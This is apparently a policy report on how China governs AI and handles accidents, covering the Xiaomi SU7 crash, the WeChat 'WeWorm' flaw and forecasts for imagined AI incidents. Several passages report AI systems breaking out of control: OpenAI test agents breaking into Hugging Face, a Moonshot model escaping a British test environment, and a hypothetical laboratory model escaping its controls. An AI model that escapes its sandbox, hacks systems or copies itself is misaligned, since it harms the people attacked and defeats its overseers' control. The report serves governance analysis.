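| Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Warnings about self-improving AI and a method for managing the risks of agents |

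The basic safety standard shows how guidance can become close to compulsory. The market regulator (SAMR) and the national standards agency (SAC) issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It is voluntary in name, but Zhang and colleagues describe its tests and paperwork as steps a provider must complete before offering a model to the public. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre that translated the standard, doubts that the stricter parts can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

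A comprehensive AI law would give these duties a firmer legal basis. In August 2026 a senior foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was accelerating its research into AI legislation. In its March work report, the legislature had promised only to strengthen this research. The newsletter article predicted that lawmakers would keep adding AI clauses to existing laws.

### Who could claim command

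China's published AI rules do not appear to put one body in charge of every kind of AI emergency. Several could claim command on the basis of their ordinary duties:

- **The CAC** regulates public AI services, guides TC260 and receives reports of cybersecurity incidents. It is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi chairs. It has the best claim when a chatbot or an agent causes harm online.
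- **The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology** supervises the technology industry and telecommunications networks. Under its plan for data security incidents, the ministry's own leading group directs the response, within a national coordination mechanism for data security.
- **The Ministry of Public Security** can investigate and arrest people, and it receives reports about attacks on critical infrastructure.
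- **The Ministry of State Security** would have a claim if officials suspected a foreign attack. Its minister, Chen Yixin, who helped lead the central guidance group in Wuhan in 2020, warned in September 2026 that advanced US models could threaten China's critical infrastructure.
- **The Ministry of Emergency Management** handles fires and industrial accidents. It could lead the rescue after a physical accident, although it would need other agencies to examine the AI system.
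- **The Central National Security Commission**, which Xi also chairs, could coordinate all of them if the leadership saw a threat to the state.

One incident could involve most of these bodies. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, stole records and shut down equipment, the CAC, the police, the industry ministry and the health authorities would each be responsible for part of the response. As at Tianjin's port, each could assume that another was in charge. They could also lose time deciding who had the power to order a company to shut down a model.

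The CAC has the strongest general claim to command the response because it already regulates AI companies and reports to a commission under Xi. But it is mainly a regulator and lacks the emergency ministry's rescue teams and the police's powers of arrest. Regular drills of the kind Miao proposed could reveal disagreements about command before an accident happens.

### Prevention as the weak part

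Zhang and colleagues argue that China's measures for preventing the worst AI emergencies remain underdeveloped. They say they are more interested in preventing such emergencies than in responding to them. China already tests public models before release, but the 31 risks in the basic safety standard mostly concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, personal rights and reliability. A model could pass those tests even if it could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade its developer's control.

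TC260 considered going further in February 2024, when a draft of its safety requirements told companies to pay attention to AI that might replicate itself, write malicious software or help make biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues propose compulsory tests for such dangerous capabilities.

They also want every developer of advanced models to adopt a frontier safety policy, in which the company commits in advance to what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of ability. If a model could guide an untrained person through a serious cyberattack, for example, the company might have to restrict access until it had stronger safeguards. The company would choose its response before it had a finished product and a launch date to protect. Regulators could refuse to register a model if its developer had no such policy.

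Voluntary efforts have not filled the gap. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese AI companies promised to test their models before release and throughout their use. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model policy with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. But a Concordia survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. Three Chinese companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety policies, but none had done so by December 2025. Eight of the 20 signatories, including Western companies, had published nothing. Some developers may test more than they disclose. DeepSeek reportedly checked its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results.

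The diagnosis is persuasive, but the proposed remedy has a gap. Registration takes place before a model's public release, but refusing it would come too late if the model escaped control during training or testing. Zhang and colleagues do recommend tests throughout development, though regulators would need a way to confirm that companies had carried them out.

Someone must also be willing to stop a model that fails. At Xiangshui, inspectors knew of the danger but nobody closed the plant. AI companies are under similar commercial pressure to keep going. In February 2026 Anthropic, the US company that published the first frontier safety policy, dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. A Chinese company would have the same reason to continue, and local officials who depended on its growth would have little incentive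 to object.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend that companies investigate incidents without blaming the people involved, so that employees describe their mistakes honestly. But official accident investigations in China usually end with a list of people to punish, so an engineer who expected the company's findings to reach government investigators would have good reason to say as little as possible.

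## How Beijing has handled AI accidents and warnings, 2025 to 2026

China's actions in real cases are a better guide than its rules to how it will behave, but there are few cases to study. The best documented are a fatal car crash in 2025 and a security flaw in WeChat in 2026. Officials have also published warnings about AI and punished people who spread AI-made rumours. None of these was a catastrophe, so they cannot show how Beijing would handle a large emergency. The record also leaves out any accidents that companies kept secret.

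### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling in Anhui province and caught fire. The three university students inside died. The car had been running Navigate on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that controls speed and changes lanes on expressways but requires the driver to keep hold of the wheel.

KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, translated from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, reconstructs the final moments from data that Xiaomi released. Roadworks had diverted traffic into an oncoming lane, and the car was travelling at 116 km/h. The system detected an obstacle, sounded an alert and began to slow down. The driver took over, steered left and braked at only 31 percent pressure, and the car hit the barrier at 97 km/h. The article gives the time between alert and impact as two seconds in one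 place and about four in another.

An industry insider told 36Kr that this kind of system detects objects much less reliably beyond 60 metres. A car at 116 km/h covers that distance in less than two seconds. Xiaomi had claimed that its automatic emergency braking could detect a stationary vehicle and stop the car from 135 km/h. The emergency braking apparently did not engage at Tongling, and the owner's manual listed construction materials among the things the system might miss.

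Xiaomi gave its driving data to the police and published a statement on 1 April, three days after the crash, Caixin reported. According to Fortune (2025), the statement did not mention deaths or injuries. Xiaomi's shares fell by about 5 percent that day. That evening the company's founder, Lei Jun, promised not to evade responsibility but said Xiaomi had not yet had access to the car (China Daily).

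The published data helped Xiaomi by showing that the driver was in control at the moment of impact. They were incomplete, and outsiders could not check them against the full record. They may well be accurate, since the police had the rest and could have exposed a false account. But Huang (2025) reported in *Families Demand Answers After Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash* that the victims' families were still waiting for answers on 2 April, and people were also asking about the car's battery and emergency design.

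Officials did not suppress news of the crash. Shen reports in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* that the Tongling authorities announced a special investigation team. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reported that the crash drew wide attention on the social media platform Weibo. Chinese journalists questioned engineers about the system's weaknesses, and an outlet in Qingdao interviewed the driver's mother, who had warned her daughter not to rely on it. Censors may still have removed individual posts.

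After the Tianjin explosion, censors also seemed to tolerate criticism of a private company more than criticism of the government. The SU7 crash is not known to have embarrassed any official, so it is weak evidence of how censors would treat an accident involving an AI system that a local government had promoted or a regulator had approved.

Lei Jun said much less in public after his first response. He posted 21 times on Weibo in April, mostly company advertisements, compared with 33 times in the last week of March (South China Morning Post). In a video for employees that leaked on 16 May, he described "a storm of doubts, criticism and blame" and promised to make Xiaomi's cars the safest in their class, according to Caixin.

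### New rules within weeks

By mid-May, less than seven weeks after the crash, the industry ministry and other authorities had tightened control over how carmakers could promote and deploy driver assistance. Fortune reported that they were also setting new standards for batteries and for recessed door handles, which can stop working. By early July regulators were finalising stricter safety rules for driver assistance, according to the OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents.

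China took more than ten years after the Tianjin explosion to pass a law on hazardous chemicals. The car regulators acted faster after the crash, but the comparison is too generous to them because a ministry can issue rules much faster than a legislature can pass a law. They may also have been drafting some of the rules before the crash, though they still acted without waiting for a second accident.

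Quick action was easier because the industry ministry already had authority over carmakers, the public could easily understand the danger, and no senior official needed protecting. Delay would also have put more people at risk. KrASIA reported that carmakers expected to sell nearly 10 million cars with highway navigation in China in 2025, almost half of all new passenger cars. Some of these cars cost less than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

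Limits on advertising address a real problem, drivers' excessive trust in the system. The driver at Tongling, for example, had told her mother that the technology was proven. But the limits do not make a car better at detecting a barrier, so the speed of the first measures is not evidence that regulators had solved the technical problem.

### A worm that could spread through WeChat

In the summer of 2026, a flaw in WeChat, which most people in China use, put far more people at risk than the car fire at Tongling. Unlike the fire, which passing drivers could see, the flaw gave no visible sign. Calif, a security company in California, found it with the help of AI and used it to build a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to the next.

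Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) explains how an attack would work:

1. The attacker calls someone on WeChat who has accepted the attacker as a contact.
2. While the phone is ringing, the worm exploits a bug in the software that handles calls and takes over the account. The victim does not have to answer.
3. The worm uses the stolen account to call the victim's contacts and takes over their accounts in the same way.

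Declining the call stops one attempt, but the attacker can call again while the victim is asleep. Calif demonstrated the worm on three of its own phones and estimated that a real attack could compromise more than a billion phones or accounts. Its staff needed about two days to find the bug and write the first working attack, and another week to build the worm. Calif says such work used to take a larger team months.

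Calif reported the bug to Tencent, WeChat's owner, on 24 July. The next day Calif lost access to its WeChat accounts until 29 July. Calif gives no reason for the ban, which may have been an automatic response to suspicious activity. On 21 August Tencent released new versions of the app that blocked the attack, and a week later Calif confirmed that a change on Tencent's servers protected every user. Calif made the bug public on 8 September. Neither Tencent nor the researchers found any sign that criminals had used it, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI-Built "WeWorm" Threat Exposed as Tencent Patches WeChat Vulnerability* (2026).

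The public therefore heard about the flaw 46 days after Tencent did. Security researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the company has fixed it, because publishing earlier would help attackers, so this delay was not concealment of the kind seen in Wuhan. Tencent knew that an American company had the details and might publish them, so its response does not show how quickly Tencent would have told anyone if its own staff had found such a worm already spreading.

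When a reporter asked about the worm on 9 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that she was not familiar with the specifics and that China opposed the malicious use of AI (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). Two days later she again said she was not familiar with the specifics when asked about a different matter, Anthropic's claim that people linked to the Chinese government had used its chatbot to gather information on religious and diaspora groups (Chinese Foreign Ministry). This is a stock reply, so we cannot infer from it what China's cybersecurity agencies knew.

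The Chinese news site ifeng published the exchange about WeChat the same afternoon, so censors had not banned the subject completely. But Kevin Xu, an American technology investor, told AFP that AI safety issues do not "go viral in public in China" as they do in the United States (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*). That may be true of technical warnings, though the SU7 crash did go viral, probably because it had victims and involved a popular product.

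The table compares the two cases on the six points used for the earlier crises.

| Point | SU7 crash, 2025 | WeChat flaw, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Upward reporting | Police knew at once; when Beijing heard is not public | Tencent knew from 24 July; when regulators heard is not public |
| Public disclosure | Company statement after three days | After 46 days, once Tencent had protected users |
| What forced disclosure | Three deaths on a public road | An American company's decision to publish |
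| Central takeover | None known; the city investigated | None known |
| Punishment | No official known to have lost a post | None known |
| Later reform | Tighter rules on driver assistance within seven weeks | No specific reform known |

Neither case required the centre to take over, so the middle of the sequence seen in SARS and COVID-19 remains untested for AI.

### Chen Yixin's warning

On 13 September, five days after Calif's announcement, state security minister Chen Yixin published an essay on AI in a magazine run by the CAC. The timing may be a coincidence, since the CAC opened its annual cybersecurity week the next day. The finance site JRJ published extracts in which Chen describes six dangers:

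- **Political security.** Hostile groups use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and turn people against one another.
- **Cyberattacks.** American models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it much easier to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, including those that run China's critical infrastructure.
- **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign intelligence agencies collect data with AI, and Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign AI products.
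- **Technological monopoly.** Other countries use export controls and closed systems to hold back their rivals.
- **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms can worsen prejudice, and it is hard to assign responsibility when an automated system makes a decision.
- **War.** Armies now use AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Most of these dangers come from foreign governments or hostile groups. An accident caused by a Chinese company's own system would fit best under social governance, the fifth of the six headings. None of the headings is about humans losing control of AI, although the safety framework that TC260 released the following day discusses that danger at length. Xi had told an AI conference in Shanghai in July that AI should "always remain under human control", AsiaOne reports. Chen's headings probably differ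 because his ministry's job is to catch spies and protect the party-state.

Chen did criticise one kind of software that many people in China installed in the first half of 2026, open-source AI agents nicknamed "lobsters". He warned that outsiders could take remote control of a user's device and that private information could leak. He called these problems structural, which suggests that he did not think quick fixes would solve them.

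His proposals include closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, and faster work on AI laws (China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026)). He did not propose slowing AI down. In David Cowhig's 2026 translation of the essay, innovation is the "primary driving force" and security is the "baseline requirement".

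When a minister of state security treats AI as a threat to the state, other ministries have more reason to act. But the same approach can also let officials who suspect a foreign attack justify keeping the details secret, even from hospitals or companies that need them to protect themselves. That would be a particular problem after an accident whose cause was unclear at first.

Regulators' technical work still lags behind Chen's concerns about hacking. In July 2026 an institute under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety test for AI models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026). The test has six parts: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It also covers attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. None of the six parts measures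 how well a model can break into other people's computers.

### Penalties for AI-made rumours

The authorities have acted more forcefully against false information. In the summer of 2026, people in several parts of China used AI to invent reports about floods, other disasters and exams. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Public Harm and Disrupts Disaster Response in China* reports that the rumours caused panic and disrupted emergency work, and that the authorities imposed administrative and criminal penalties. A related OECD entry, *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Harm to Businesses and Disaster Response in China*, adds that fake material damaged companies' reputations and affected share prices. The response included bans on platforms and closer monitoring.

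Both entries are short summaries written by AI, and neither gives the number of people punished or the length of any sentences they received. The entries show that such punishments happen, but not how harsh or common they are.

These cases differ from that of Li Wenliang, whose warning was largely correct. A fabricated flood video can send rescuers to the wrong place, and most governments would want to stop it. The risk comes in the first hours after a real accident, when police may not know which videos are genuine. At Tianjin, the supposed rumour about cyanide in the sewage was close to the truth. Realistic AI-made videos let officials dismiss real footage as fake more believably, and they give witnesses a new reason to hesitate before posting it.

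### American incidents and calls to slow down

Beijing has used AI incidents in the United States mainly to argue about American technology and motives. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful, according to AsiaOne. Chinese developers say such open models help defenders because anyone can inspect and adapt them, but that openness also lets anyone remove their safeguards.

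Chinese models have also had safety failures. In August, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot got past the barriers of a British government test environment. AsiaOne's report on the incident includes no comment from Moonshot or the Chinese authorities.

On the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for AI companies to slow down their most advanced work. Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. He said that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation, but he also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. He argued that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger.

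The Global Times called Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only harm efforts to govern AI. His reply, published in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026), did not discuss whether the danger Amodei described was real.

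Rao (2026) points out in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that China rejected the calls just as its own security minister, Chen, was warning about AI. The two positions can be reconciled because Chen thinks foreign powers may use AI against China, which would make falling behind a danger too. President Trump also played down the calls for a slowdown, arguing that the United States was ahead and should stay there.

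The proposal was also a poor test of Beijing's willingness to slow down, because it came with chip controls that China has opposed for years. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington kept denying China the most advanced chips. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, told AFP that China worries about "security" becoming a tool to limit its technology, but he thinks both governments now understand the risks better and feel more urgency about working together.

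The leadership would face a different choice after an accident inside China, because the victims would be Chinese and nobody could dismiss the danger as an American invention. Of these cases, only the SU7 crash came close to that situation. Regulators responded by restricting how companies advertised and introduced driver assistance, but companies kept selling it.

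## Forecasting from past crises to an AI incident, 2023 to 2026

No AI accident in China is known to have drawn in the top leadership, so a forecast has to rely on other kinds of crisis. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a pessimistic forecast by Drexel and Kelley (2023) in *Foreign Affairs*, argued that the danger of AI accidents is greater in China than anywhere else. Drexel and Kelley were American researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a general study of AI catastrophes by Drexel and Caleb Withers, made a similar claim.

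The 2024 report counts an event as a catastrophe if it demands the highest level of state response and causes large losses that the state cannot manage at first. Zhang and colleagues put the threshold at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. A driverless taxi accident that killed several people would meet neither definition. The CNAS argument is therefore mostly about larger events, though much of its evidence would also apply to smaller ones.

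### The CNAS argument

The argument has four premises: haste, optimism about technology, censorship of accidents and poor crisis management.

China wants to be the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Drexel and Kelley think a country trying to catch up usually accepts more risk than the leader. They cite the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise quickly, during which an estimated 30 million people starved between 1959 and 1961. They also cite China's rush into commercial satellite launches in the 1990s, when a rocket crashed into a Chinese town.

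The satellite case supports the premise better than the famine does, because farm policy and officials' false reports caused the famine, rather than a new technology. American AI companies are also in a hurry, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test at an American company. But known incidents don't show which country has more accidents, because American companies and outside evaluators publish more about American incidents.

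The premise about optimism rests on an Ipsos survey published in 2022, in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said that optimism alone does not make China more dangerous. She was more worried about what produces it, including a loose safety culture and a lack of news about accidents. The survey may also be out of date. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, describes growing anxiety about jobs and adds that tight censorship makes the Party very aware of what angers people online.

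Drexel and Kelley call the effect of censorship "disaster amnesia". If people never hear about accidents, they cannot demand change, and companies face few consequences for their mistakes. They say the reforms after the melamine scandal and the Wenzhou train crash had limited effects on public safety. That is too dismissive, because Beijing passed a food safety law after the melamine scandal, and slowed its trains and checked the network after the crash. The chemical explosions that followed Tianjin fit their argument better.

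Officials can also learn from failures that the public never hears about. Yang describes an inspection that China's legislature began in 2018 to see how eight provinces and regions were enforcing the infectious diseases law. It found weak local disease control, unstable funding and poor coordination between departments. Officials therefore knew about several of the system's weaknesses before the outbreak in Wuhan and had not corrected them, a failure that amnesia doesn't explain.

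The record best supports the premise about crisis management. Drexel and Kelley argue that officials hide bad news to protect their careers, which lets small problems grow. In the 1990s, at least one million people in China caught HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed the evidence for years, and many later won promotion. After the SARS cover-up, China spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another. Even so, by Drexel and Kelley's count, seven million people left Wuhan before the government acknowledged on 20 January 2020 that COVID-19 spread between people.

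This premise is about what happens after an accident, whereas haste and optimism affect how often accidents happen. The two combine as follows:

chance of a catastrophe = chance of an accident × chance that the accident grows into a catastrophe

Suppose the United States and China each have a 10 percent chance of a dangerous AI accident in a given year. If one in ten such accidents becomes a catastrophe in the United States and two in ten do in China, their yearly chances of a catastrophe are 1 percent and 2 percent. Poor crisis management could therefore make a catastrophe twice as likely in China even if Chinese developers were just as careful as American ones. Crisis management would matter much less for an accident that did all its damage within minutes, before anyone could report it.

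Drexel and Kelley also anticipate two objections. The first is that China regulates AI more than the United States does. They reply that its rules mainly keep companies obedient and suppress information that threatens the government. The second is that Chinese models are less advanced and so less dangerous. They reply that developers can copy an advanced model and remove its safeguards. The first reply has held up less well than the second, because China's safety frameworks now discuss loss of control at length.

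*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) lists their article among works that present AI as an arms race with China, and objects that people use this idea to justify abandoning established safety standards. The objection applies better to some uses of the article than to the article itself, which calls for American companies and the US government to strengthen their own safety work. But the article does not systematically compare accident rates or cover-ups in the two countries, so it cannot establish how much more dangerous China is.

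### How long the earlier delays lasted

One reply to CNAS is that China now discloses crises faster than it did in 2003. The table gives the number of days since officials first learned of each crisis. "Central takeover" means the top leadership openly took charge or sent a senior figure to do so. A "senior" official is a minister, provincial leader or someone of higher rank.

| Crisis | Start of the count | First public notice | Admission of the main thing withheld | Central takeover | First senior dismissal |
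|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 January 2003: experts in Heyuan conclude that a virus is causing the illness | 39 days | 108 days (Beijing's much higher case count) | 105 days | 108 days |
| Tianjin | 12 August 2015: first fire crew arrives | Less than 1 day | 177 days (full list of chemicals, and who approved the site) | Less than 1 day | None clearly for the explosion; after 6 days, an investigation of the national safety regulator's head |
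| Wuhan | 27 December 2019: a doctor reports a family with unexplained pneumonia | 4 days | 24 days (spread between people) | 24 days | 48 days |

The first public notice came almost ten times faster in Wuhan than in Guangdong, and the most important admission came more than four times faster. Faster gene sequencing and the online leak in Wuhan explain part of the difference.

China's central leadership also responded faster once it knew of an outbreak. In 2003 it took charge 87 days after the health ministry's experts reached Guangzhou, and in 2020 it did so 20 days after Wuhan formally alerted Beijing. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because SARS arrived during a change of government.

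These figures depend heavily on the starting dates. Local health workers had noticed SARS by mid-December 2002, and counting from then gives the "about four months" of cover-up that Drexel and Kelley report. At Tianjin, some port officials knew about Ruihai's improper approvals more than two years before the fire. Counting from then would give Tianjin the longest delay of the three.

A shorter delay also helps only if the danger spreads slowly enough. Wuhan's authorities disclosed their outbreak far faster than Guangdong's had disclosed SARS, but COVID-19 still spread beyond the city. The WeChat worm could have moved from phone to phone without anyone answering a call, so even a four-day delay might be too long for an AI-assisted attack.

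### Other reasons for optimism

China's prompt announcement of H7N9 bird flu in 2013 is the clearest counterexample to the CNAS argument, although no company or official had caused that outbreak. The 2025 health laws should also help, though according to Yang they would help less in the uncertain first days.

China's leaders have also become more outspoken about AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang as saying at the 2025 World Economic Forum that reckless competition between countries over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. A later edition quotes Xi's call in 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems. The memo collects statements that suggest China wants to cooperate, so they are not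 a balanced sample.

In 2023 Drexel thought Chinese experts who wrote about AI safety seemed peripheral, and Kelley asked whether Beijing's support for international standards was "all for show". Xi has now expressed the concern himself, which makes it harder to call peripheral. Zhang and colleagues report that the Chinese experts Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan signed an international statement in September 2024 asking governments to prepare for AI emergencies. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter, describes a senior Chinese legal scholar's proposal to let the central government pause AI systems that threaten human existence.

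But even when China's leaders are worried about a danger, they may not hear about it when it arises. According to Yang, Xi told officials in January 2018 to stay vigilant against major infectious diseases such as SARS. Almost two years later, Wuhan's hospitals bypassed the reporting network.

### What three cases can support

SARS, Tianjin and Wuhan cannot show how often officials hide a crisis. Even if officials concealed important facts in only 37 percent of large crises, three cases picked at random would all involve concealment about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). These three cases were also not picked at random, since they are famous partly because they went badly.

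The three crises are better evidence of how concealment works. Documents and witnesses show who had the information in each case, who blocked it and what that person stood to lose. Similar motives appeared in two epidemics and an industrial accident, under two leaders, so they are unlikely to be specific to one city or one kind of danger. The mine cover-ups and the suspicious bunching of reported deaths below official limits add many smaller examples.

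The bias towards crises that became public also distorts the delays in the table. Suppose ten AI laboratories have dangerous failures. News of four leaks within a month, and the other six never become public. A researcher who knew only about the four would wrongly conclude that news of such failures comes out within a month. The delays are therefore a poor guide to an incident that insiders could hide completely.

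The record could also overstate how often the party-state handles danger badly, even while it understates how long secrets last. Few people will write about a problem that officials report promptly and colleagues fix.

### Where AI differs

Beijing has far fewer AI developers to watch than hospitals or chemical plants. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a CNAS report on the risks Chinese AI poses to the United States, counts at least seven leading ones: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. The CAC's registry already covers public AI products, and state experts test some models. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 report in which a government-affiliated institute examined 15 code-writing models from Chinese developers and rated two high risk.

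News from a large AI company could therefore reach Beijing without passing through a county, a city and a province. Remler adds that no Chinese company is legally or politically able to refuse a request from the Party, so an order to shut down a model would probably take effect quickly. But the registry does not cover models that a company is still testing internally. A regulator who approved a model would also share the blame if it failed, much like the officials who approved Ruihai's warehouse.

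Many AI accidents would kill no one, unlike the epidemics and the Tianjin explosion. Harm without deaths can still be obvious, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars in share value. But if a model copied itself to other machines, the only evidence might be computer records, which its developer would control.

Beijing could stop trains from leaving Wuhan in 2020, but it cannot use mass mobilisation to recall an open-weight AI model from computers abroad. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run it independently. The seven developers Remler assesses belong to an industry that routinely publishes weights. Publication has one safety advantage, because it lets foreigners test models and find flaws without China's help. Remler reports, for instance, that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12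 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

Unlike SARS, AI has strategic value, which gives the leadership its own reason for secrecy. China's 2026 five-year plan puts AI first on its list of frontier technologies, and the military wants to use it. Disclosing a failure could show the United States what a Chinese model can do and where it is weak. Beijing would also hesitate to close a leading developer for long, because that would damage its national plans much more than shutting a chemical plant.

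Foreign governments might be the first to detect an AI incident. Drexel and Kelley compare a future AI accident to the 1986 nuclear disaster at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Swedish workers detected the radiation two days later, and Moscow then had to acknowledge the accident. In January 2020, cases in Thailand and Japan similarly showed that COVID-19 had spread beyond China. Stolen data or attacks on foreign computers could also reveal an AI incident, but a model that stays inside a laboratory emits nothing that other countries could measure.

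A direct channel between governments might bring out some information earlier. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), published by CISS, a Tsinghua University research centre, reports that the Chinese and American leaders agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. An agreement to talk does not oblige either side to report an accident, and Chinese officials might expect Washington to use any admission to argue for tighter chip controls.

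An AI incident could also be the fault of national policy. In 2003 and 2020 the central government could dismiss local leaders and present itself as the rescuer. That would be harder if the CAC had approved the model, a ministry had paid for it and Xi had urged companies to use it. The closest precedents are the six days in January 2020 when Beijing kept its own pandemic warning secret, and the narrow count of deaths after zero-COVID ended. No central official is known to have lost a post over either. The problem would matter more in an incident involving an advanced model that Beijing had championed than in a driverless taxi accident, where a city and a company could take the blame.

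### When a crisis leads to reform

A crisis may change little even after everyone knows about it. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, ask when crises produce lasting international rules. They compare the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19, and find that four things matter:

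- **Framing:** people understand the event as a shared threat and not an isolated failure.
- **Authority:** someone whom others accept as legitimate can make decisions quickly.
- **Existing channels:** laws, institutions or emergency procedures are already in place.
- **Incentives:** enough powerful people continue to benefit from the reform after the emergency.

The financial crisis met these conditions because it hurt all the major economies at once and central banks already had the means to act. COVID-19 did not meet them, because governments disagreed about its origin and blamed one another. The paper has only three cases, as few as this report has for China, and it is about international agreements, so it supports only cautious conclusions about Chinese domestic policy.

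Within China, the central leadership can supply authority almost at will, and the CAC and the ministries already provide channels, but incentives are the weak point. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese AI policy has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how advanced and how prosperous the leadership thinks China is. The leadership might therefore loosen strict controls adopted after an accident if the economy weakened or American models pulled further ahead.

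### Forecasts for three incidents

The forecasts below are inferences from the record, and no source makes them. They apply to the three imagined incidents: driverless taxis that kill several people, a Chinese company's AI agents that break into foreign hospitals, and a model that escapes its controls inside a laboratory for two days. Each percentage is a rough estimate of the chance that the forecast would be correct.

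| Question | Taxi accident | Attack on foreign hospitals | Laboratory incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns first? | Witnesses and city police, with Beijing informed within a day (95%) | Foreign victims or security firms, before Chinese regulators (65%) | Company staff, who do not tell regulators within four hours (85%) |
| What stays hidden? | Full software records and approval files, for at least three months (80%) | The company's role, which Beijing does not confirm within a month (75%) | The whole incident, with no official announcement within a year (90%) |
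| Which body leads? | The city investigates and the industry ministry writes new rules (65%) | The CAC, under the Party commission that Xi chairs (55%) | If Beijing finds out, a small closed group that includes the CAC and state security (60%) |
| Who is punished? | Company managers or engineers (85%); a minister or provincial leader loses a post (5%) | Company staff (60%); a minister loses a post (5%) | No official, at least publicly (95%) |
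| Does central control last two years? | Yes, over driverless vehicles (75%) | Yes, over powerful AI agents (60%) | Yes, through private orders to leading developers, if Beijing finds out (55%) |

The taxi forecasts are the best supported because the Xiaomi crash and the Wenzhou collision are close precedents. Beijing left the Xiaomi investigation to the city, but a fault shared by every taxi running the same software would alarm other cities too. If 30 or more people died, the State Council would probably take over the investigation (80%), as it does for mine accidents with that many deaths. Local transport officials would be more likely to be punished if they had waived tests to attract the company.

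Regulators would very likely suspend the taxi service within days (90%). OECD's *China Delays Mass Production of Self-Driving Cars After Fatal AI Crash* (2025) records that China postponed plans to mass-produce self-driving cars after a fatal accident, which shows that regulators are willing to delay a promising product. The cause would be easy to explain, and the industry ministry already has power over carmakers, which would meet two of Chatham House's conditions for reform. Other AI developers would probably notice little change.

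In the hospital case, the Chinese foreign ministry would most likely first say it was unaware of the details or that China opposes hacking (80%). Foreign investigators could publish technical evidence, but Beijing could dispute who had controlled the agents. The state security ministry might lead the response instead of the CAC (25%), particularly if officials suspected that a foreign agency had hijacked the company's system. If the company had been working for China's own security services, Beijing would be very unlikely to give an honest public account.

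Private cooperation is more plausible. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Wilkinson and colleagues note that companies and government specialists shared information informally, and that an independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address. Chinese and foreign engineers might exchange enough information to stop the agents within a week (50%). A binding international agreement within two years is much less likely (10%), because the victims would blame one country. An agreement would be more likely if the agents had also attacked Chinese hospitals, because China would then be a victim too.

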